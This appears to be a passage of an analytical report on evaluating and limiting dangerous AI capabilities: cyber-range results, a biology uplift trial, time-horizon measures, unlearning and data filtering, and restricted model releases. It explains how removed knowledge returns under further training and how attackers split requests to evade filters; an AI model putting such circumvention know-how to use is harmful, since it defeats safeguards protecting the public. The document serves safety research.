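The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap a great deal. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time, so the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. But the newer version also finished a range the earlier one couldn't complete, Cooling Tower, which is based on industrial equipment. The difference between three and six hardly matters for an inability argument, because a single success refutes the claim that the model can't do the task.

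Cooling Tower also shows how a failure can mislead. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI noted at the time that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

The networks in these two ranges had weak defences and nobody was trying to keep the model out, so AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It built Zero Energy partly to find out. This network belongs to a fictional research company and has automated protection against malicious software, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a separate computer for administrators. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. They spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to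 Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Mathur gives the counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and notes that an unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the most protected part of the network. They did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. Supervised fine-tuning would have been of limited use for predicting their success, because testers had no known solution to demonstrate.

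Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. The token figure is about 29 times the limit in AISI's standard tests, but a criminal could easily afford the run.

The result still has important limits. The developers of Zero Energy accidentally left a gap in its router that let the models reach internal services from the start, although the models still had no login. One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. The simulation had no employees, no cloud services and no security team to notice an intruder. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. This suits an inability argument, which is about what the model can do without safeguards, but the results therefore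 don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

Most of the other conditions made the task easier than a real attack, though better scaffolding or a skilled human partner might have made the models more effective. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' skill, but not their chances against a real company with a good security team, which AISI has not yet measured.

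### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology is harder to test because success depends on what a person does with the model's advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomised trial of such advice so far. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

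The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This result is not enough to conclude that the models were no help, and therefore not dangerous.

But the trial was too small to support that conclusion. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, but so few participants in either group succeeded that the ratio between the two rates could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. If access to the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36 per cent of the time. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

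Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the others. They also got at least as far at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate, calculated after the trial, is uncertain, but it fits a modest benefit better than none.

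The participants also did not get the best out of the models. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a novice could not easily spot. Practice might not have helped much, because the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Still, the trial measured what beginners achieved with the models, whereas an inability argument has to cover what a determined, well-prepared person could achieve.

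The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. A terrorist would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project. These obstacles are real, but they don't depend on the model's lack of skill.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved since mid-2025, and people have become more used to them. The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology questions exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that models can't help. Four people completed the sequence with a model.

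### When the tests become too easy

Inability arguments also need tests that are hard enough for the model to fail. One common measure of a model's progress is its *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known version, for software tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. By May 2026, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, the tests can show that its horizon is long but not how long.

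AISI had the same problem with its cyber tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon, and therefore can't measure a margin of safety for the models where it matters most.

Even when a time horizon can be measured, it can give a misleading safety margin. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for a model barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. If a developer's model manages 3-minute tasks and the dangerous task takes 30 minutes, the model may need to improve very little to close that tenfold gap. A tenfold gap from 30 minutes to 5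 hours would be much safer.

Trends in time horizons also affect how long an argument will hold for a developer's next models. Suppose the current model reliably completes hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, and a dangerous attack would take an expert eight. The model's horizon would have to double three times to reach the attack. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 8 months, which would give the developer two years. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which shortens that to about 14 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

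METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, states that models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

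Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons exaggerate what models can do in real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where research tasks are messier than test questions. The length of task that models can reliably complete there has grown more slowly than the charts predict. If he is right, a long horizon on a benchmark overstates the danger in fields that resemble ordinary research. His argument is less reassuring about hacking, because a computer can easily check whether a break-in has worked, and models have improved fastest at tasks that can be checked this way.

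### Which dangers the argument still covers

The inability argument remains strong for small, old or narrow models. The small model that sorts support tickets can't write a valid database command, and testers could give it much easier programming tasks to confirm that it is far from being able to hack a company. The developer would still have to consider what the model could learn from further training, especially if the weights are public, but the margin is probably large enough to allow for that.

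For the most capable models, the inability argument no longer covers attacks on small company networks. Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network by April 2026, and by December two models could take over one with much better protection. It is unknown whether they could defeat an alert security team. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that they could. But the lack of a demonstration is not evidence of inability, and the network's safety would depend largely on the team's monitoring. Clymer and colleagues call an argument that relies on such restrictions a *control* argument. Its steps are much the same as those of the inability argument, except that the model has to fail with the restrictions in place.

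In biology, a developer might still be able to argue that a model cannot help an untrained person carry out the whole process of making a dangerous virus. The physical work is difficult, and the novices in the trial rarely finished even a simplified version. But that evidence is from mid-2025, and it doesn't cover trained biologists, who are better at recognising a model's mistakes. To make this argument about a current model, the developer would need a new and larger trial.

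Developers also test whether models can speed up AI research, because this could make every other capability arrive sooner. METR spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the capability threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

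Staff told METR that people using AI assistance, not AI working alone, still did most of the research. So it may be true that no current model can run a research programme by itself, and the poor results on tasks that require judgement support this. But that doesn't mean models can't accelerate research, because a model that can't choose a good research question can still help the person who chooses it work twice as fast.

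Clymer and colleagues expected the inability argument to weaken in this way. They reasoned that any system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, because many of those abilities are ordinary skills used for harm. The argument is therefore most useful for a specific danger that requires something the model clearly lacks, such as physical skill or long-term judgement. It no longer applies once a new model, or a better way of using the old one, supplies the missing ability.

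## Experiments on removing dangerous capabilities

If tests show that a model can help someone make a weapon, its developer could try to remove that ability and keep the others. Suppose the model has learned about a dangerous virus from scientific papers. Refusal training teaches it to decline questions about the virus but leaves the knowledge in place. *Unlearning* alters the finished model so that it answers those questions badly. *Data filtering* deletes the papers before training starts, so the model never learns what they contain.

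An unlearned model and a filtered one may get the same low score on questions about the virus but respond differently to further training. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little training can make it usable again, whereas a model that never had it must learn it from the beginning. Researchers therefore measure how much training it takes to restore an ability. This measurement matters most for models with open weights, because anyone can train them.

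### Unlearning

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous work but fairly harmless in itself. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A good unlearning method should lower a model's score on these questions without lowering its score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects.

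Li and colleagues also proposed a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, the layer's representation of the text. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, hazardous text produces a fixed random list, while harmless text produces the same list as before. Let h(x) be the new representation of a text x, h₀(x) the original one, u a random direction, and c and α constants. Training then minimises:

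- average of ‖h(x) − cu‖² over hazardous texts + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over harmless texts

The later layers receive noise whenever the subject is hazardous, so the model's answers become little better than guesses. But this formula doesn't require the knowledge to be removed from the weights. The model could satisfy it by learning to recognise hazardous text and scramble the processing that follows.

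Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether a model could recover unlearned facts through a process that could not have taught it those facts. For facts learned in the original training, the model regained 88 per cent of its earlier accuracy, which suggests that unlearning had left most of the information in place.

Later tests gave similar results. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model regained most of its hazardous abilities after very little further training on unrelated material. They concluded that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, since both mainly hide knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood further training.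 Nearly all of the WMDP biology score came back, and with the older methods harmless text was enough to restore it. A company that trained such a model further on its own documents could restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

The same paper suggests a partial remedy for developers who keep the weights on their own servers. After a customer trains a model, the developer can repeat the unlearning step, which takes little compute, before the customer uses the model. This doesn't work once the weights are public.

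Unlearning can also damage harmless abilities. The survey reports that a model may treat words from the hazardous texts as a trigger and give worse answers to innocent questions that contain them. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that closely related skills are especially vulnerable because harmless and hazardous work in a field use the same vocabulary, and the first half of a model's layers represents them in much the same way. A method that protects trivia and everyday programming may therefore still harm the model's ability to do legitimate virology.

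Some developers leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running, for example by editing its internal activity or filtering its reasoning. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that this preserves general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention.

Newer methods are better at keeping removed knowledge from returning, though it is hard to say by how much. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models from which knowledge had initially been removed equally well, and found that less of it returned with its method than without it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes each of the model's weight matrices as a whole instead of entry by entry. With every unlearning objective tested, this made the removed material harder to recover, and the best combination of method and objective stayed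 close to a model that had never been trained on the material.

These are real improvements, but a low score before recovery is still weak evidence of a low score afterwards. *BLADE* (2026) reports a leakage score (lower is better) of 0.01 for its method on one test, compared with about 0.6 to 1.8 for seven older methods, but further training on the forgotten material still damaged the result. Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning looks more robust when researchers have just taught the model the facts it is supposed to forget. Several studies do this with invented facts for convenience, but a dangerous model would have learned its facts from the bulk of its training data.

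### Filtering the training data

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data may be easier than removing it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without material related to biological threats.

Their filter first searches each document for terms from a relevant list. About 92 per cent of the documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A strict version of the filter deletes the rest. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, sends them to a small classifier and keeps those it labels harmless. The filtering accounted for less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training.

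Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the WMDP biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that test, the filtered models performed no better than chance. On general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

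The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge. These results are much better evidence of inability than a low score alone, because they suggest that the models have little hidden knowledge to recover.

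Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can train a model for 100 steps can probably train it for a few thousand more, but they think good training material would be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000, and those are only a harmless substitute for dangerous material. That difficulty would stop many individuals, but probably not a government.

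The researchers also tried teaching the model false information about biological threats, hoping this would make the model even harder to correct. It didn't help and often raised the model's score, perhaps because the model learned which answers sound like biology even from false documents.

A filter also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) points out that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A developer can discard less harmless text by letting more hazardous documents through.

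An Anthropic experiment shows that filtering pretraining data can have only a modest effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which they describe as a 33 per cent reduction. The original advantage over guessing was fairly small, and two thirds of it remained. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

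Choosing a filter was also difficult. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed far too much compute to run on everything, so Chen and colleagues used it only to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. A model trained on data filtered this way had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy on test documents, and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

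Deleting whole documents can discard useful text, since the dangerous material may take up only a single paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filter individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. Training then either lets the model read these tokens without learning to predict them or replaces them with a blank.

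Blanking the tokens worked best. The largest model trained this way scored about as well as chance on two medical exams, and its free-form answers to health questions were correct at most a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Rathi and Radford found that it predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, the figure was about 30 times less.

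The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation, because computation in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the largest model would have used only about 870 times as much as the smallest. There is a clear advantage over deleting documents, though its exact size is uncertain.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but larger models also needed less further training, relative to their original training, to recover the missing medical knowledge. RMU's resistance to recovery fell faster with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring a model trained with blanked tokens took 13 times as much text as restoring an RMU model, but restoring a model trained without the medical documents took only 1.5 times as much. The latter figure is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, filters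 and comparisons, so neither gives a general figure for how well filtering resists recovery.

After refusal training, the model with blanked tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, even though a model that knows no medicine might be expected to be bad at recognising them. Rathi and Radford think the model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. It was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who filtered out both subjects would find it hard to train the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

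Developers already use some filtering. OpenAI said it filtered the training data of its open-weights model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But O'Brien and colleagues found that no major developer had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result, so outsiders can't tell how well filtering works in commercial models.

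### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A filter fails when it misses dangerous documents. *Gradient routing* is meant to address this by training the model on everything but confining the dangerous knowledge to a part that the developer can later delete. In ordinary training, each example changes weights throughout the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that examples on a chosen subject mainly affect the part reserved for that subject.

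In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers applied this method to 20 tokens related to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They then deleted the reserved part and retrained the model on some virology text. Its average prediction error rose by 0.182 on biology texts related to threats and by 0.032 on ordinary web pages, which means it became about 20 per cent more uncertain about the next token on the biology texts and 3 per cent more uncertain on the web pages. The effect was selective but small, and it doesn't show that the model had lost any practical ability.

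Shilov and colleagues improved the method and called their version *selective gradient masking*. It treats training text differently depending on its label:

| Training text | Reserved part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | Learns | Stays the same |
| Labelled as harmless | Switched off | Learns |
| Unlabelled | Learns | Learns |

The last row shows why the method tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has specialised in, say, biology, training on an unlabelled biology article will mostly change that part too, because the model already processes biology there. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a small model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of Spanish.

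They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general knowledge, it had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. It also learned more slowly, which was equivalent to losing 5 or 6 per cent of the computation. Restoring biology to its original level took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. The original training contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have had to repeat roughly two thirds of it. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science did equally well on this measure, but it left the model with less knowledge of those subjects.

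Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. If E₁ is the main part of a layer, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0, then the layer's output for an input h is:

- m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h), with m₁ always 1

Setting an mᵢ to 0 switches off the corresponding subject. A developer could turn on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. With four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), one training run replaced five, each on differently filtered data. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and that the gap between models with and without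 a subject widened with size.

A method can match filtering without fully removing an ability. In a simpler test with children's stories, switching off a type of story left the model as good at predicting such stories as an ordinary model with 61 per cent of its training. Filtering out the stories gave 65 per cent. A model trained on thousands of other stories can predict much of a new kind. The recovery test for GRAM was also weak, since it used about half a million tokens, far fewer than the 92 million in the Wikipedia study. Roland and colleagues expect that training on more tokens would partly restore the ability.

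Distillation is another way to leave hidden knowledge behind. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first used unlearning to suppress an ability in one model, then trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate that model's outputs. The new network learns from the old model's outputs and does not inherit its weights, so knowledge that never appears in those outputs is unlikely to be passed on. Rathi and Radford report that such a copy can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of further training. The new network also needed as many training steps as the original, so the method takes much more compute than unlearning alone.

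### Facts and skills

Most of these successes involve knowledge that is easy to separate from the rest. A detail about a pathogen may appear in a few hundred papers, and a model that has never read them can still write poetry or repair a website. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge but not on toxic language because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up an insulting tone almost anywhere. They therefore expect filtering to work less well on a model's propensities than on its knowledge.

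Skills are harder to remove than facts if they overlap with other skills. The distillation study suppressed Korean in a bilingual model and arithmetic in another, and Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish. A model can write good English without any of these skills, but attacking software takes the same ability to find flaws as repairing it. Deleting every article about hacking would remove the names of known techniques and many worked examples, but would leave this ability mostly intact.

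A lower score on a test of knowledge may not mean that a model is less able to act. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a large drop in a model's performance on WMDP questions about offensive cybersecurity, with very little loss on questions about ordinary computing. Because the test only measures how well the model answers questions, the drop doesn't show that the model would be any worse at breaking into a computer. Similarly, Rathi and Radford warn that their classifier identifies text containing medical knowledge, which is not always the text that gives a model medical ability.

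While training Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, according to the company's announcement, quoted by ITPro. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, reports that its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, although the new model was more capable overall. The efforts may have held back an improvement, or the other changes to the model may have done little for hacking. Only a comparison with a copy trained without these efforts could settle the question. Either way, cyber ability did not clearly fall from one model to the next, so Anthropic at best slowed its growth.

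With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic took a milder approach and left out training aimed specifically at cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reports that the model's cyber performance rose anyway, as a by-product of its general improvement. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5, a model with much stronger cyber abilities. But Opus 5 turned its findings into working attacks in only 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so in 13.

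Judging by those two results, finding a flaw seems to come with general programming skill, while exploiting it may depend more on specialised practice, which a developer can leave out of training. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi adds that on two other tests of exploitation, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when it had two hours but fell behind when it had six. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.1 states that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. The models may differ in many other ways, so the missing training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even a model that can find flaws but not exploit them is still useful to attackers who know how to exploit them.

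In biology, too, a model can learn from harmless experiments how to work out why someone's cell cultures keep dying. Filtering out the details of pathogens would make the model less useful for choosing or modifying a virus, but perhaps no less useful for the ordinary laboratory work that most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed at.

### Looking up what is missing

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did well because they had learned to read scientific English, even though they had not learned the facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, concludes that online search limits what any change to training can guarantee.

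How serious this is depends on what the user is missing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, the user could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when the answer is a single sentence on a public web page, but less convincing when the information is scattered over fifty technical papers that a beginner couldn't understand, because models are good at finding, combining and explaining such information.

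Another safeguard, *circuit breaking*, did prevent the models from using the supplied passages. Somewhat like RMU, it trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, which interferes with reading such text as well as remembering it. Circuit breaking alone wore off quickly under further training, even on harmless text. Combining it with filtering gave better protection against most attacks than either method alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information.

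A capable model might also reason its way back to missing knowledge. Methods should be easier to recover this way than observations. Someone who understands how computers store data can reinvent a technique for attacking them and immediately check whether it works, but nobody can deduce the result of a particular biological experiment from general principles with much confidence. If so, filtering will stay effective for longer in biology than in cybersecurity. The models in these experiments were too small to do much original reasoning, so the results don't settle the question.

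Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might become more effective as models grow, then less effective past some size, as larger models learn a subject from the few examples that slipped through or from material they find with search tools. They think filtering would still help, because a model that has to work out an answer in writing gives a monitor more chances to detect what it is doing. That benefit requires someone to run the monitor. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can do so, and can also decide which users get a search tool, but a person who has downloaded the weights can connect the model to the internet without a monitor.

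## Restricted releases of capable models

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories. OpenAI withheld the largest version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation. The company released larger versions over the following months and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

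Developers now have better evidence that their models could be dangerous. If removing a model's harmful ability would ruin useful ones, the developer can still limit who can use the model or what they can use it for. This *restricted access* leaves the ability in the weights, so the restriction works only while the developer controls the weights.

### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers decide which models to restrict by using *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every policy METR studied for the first edition, in August 2024, used such thresholds.

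OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model has *High* capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and *Critical* capability if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It chose areas where the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, draw a similar line. In shortened form, the definitions are:

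| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job itself with laboratory equipment |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits valuable flaws automatically | Critical: finds and exploits flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
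| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: significantly helps expert-backed teams make and use new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

The lower thresholds mostly concern how many people could cause a familiar kind of harm, while the upper ones concern harms that hardly anyone could cause before.

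A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage before release, for example if someone stole its weights.

Words like "significantly" leave a lot of room for judgement. For example, the definitions don't settle whether the estimated 1.4-fold improvement in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices counts as significant help.

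### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

Because no number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks a skill, developers need a rule for inconclusive tests. They could add safeguards only once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or add them unless tests show that it has not.

Developers have moved towards the second rule. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical,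 making it the first OpenAI model at that level.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model . A simple calculation gives a more workable version. Let q be the probability that the model has the ability, H the expected harm if it does and nobody adds safeguards, and C the cost of safeguards that would prevent this harm. Then safeguards are worth adding if

- q × H > C, or q > C/H

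If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the loss from restricting the release, a 0.1 per cent probability that the model has the dangerous ability is enough to justify the restriction. If the harm would be twice as large as the loss, the developer should wait to restrict the release until the model is more likely than not to have the ability. The precautionary rule therefore makes sense for biological weapons and attacks on power grids, but would be excessive for most smaller harms.

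The rule gives developers a reason to test well, because good evidence can clear a harmless model. But the developer also decides when the evidence is good enough. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The two statements are compatible, because CB-2 requires new weapons with extreme effects, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgement about how far the model is from that threshold.

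### Restricting users and restricting requests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to chosen partners. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Anthropic warned that malicious hackers could exploit the model's skill at finding software flaws. A trusted software company could use the same skill to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers had a comparable model.

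Restricting a model's release is a reasonable response to dual use, because a developer can check who its users are even when it can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. But defenders who are left out get no help from the model. A developer is more likely to think of including a large software company than two volunteers who maintain a small program that many hospitals rely on.

The risk of access leaking also grows with the number of partners. If each of 50 partners had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40 per cent. The developer can limit the damage by closing a compromised account, but it can't take back any attack code the outsider has already obtained.

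Two months later, Anthropic tried a different restriction. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When a user asks Fable a sensitive question, the system passes it to a weaker model to answer. The public can still use most of the stronger model's abilities, because a request to plan a holiday or rewrite a contract never triggers the safeguard. Like the filter Harding and Sharadin imagine, the safeguard limits the system the public uses but not the model inside it.

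Even an accurate filter will mostly inconvenience honest users if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and the filter catches 99 per cent of these but also 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will divert 990 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95 per cent of the diverted requests are harmless. These will come mainly from security researchers and biologists, whose ordinary work looks most like misuse.

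Passing these requests to a weaker model harms honest users less than refusing the requests does. If a refusal makes every caught request worthless to its sender, Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio is 99 ÷ 2, or about 50. If the weaker model keeps 80 per cent of the value for honest users but gives an attacker no useful help, the ratio rises to about 250. The assumption that an attacker gets no useful help is optimistic, because the weaker model may be only one generation behind.

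An attacker can also divide the work into separate requests. Finding a flaw in a program, writing a short script that sends it unusual input, and making the script run unnoticed can each look like ordinary programming. A filter that examines one request at a time may pass all three. Anthropic can look for related requests across a user's whole history, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

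### The US directive of June 2026

On 12 June, only a few days after the models were released, President Trump's administration barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American. They came back on 1 July.

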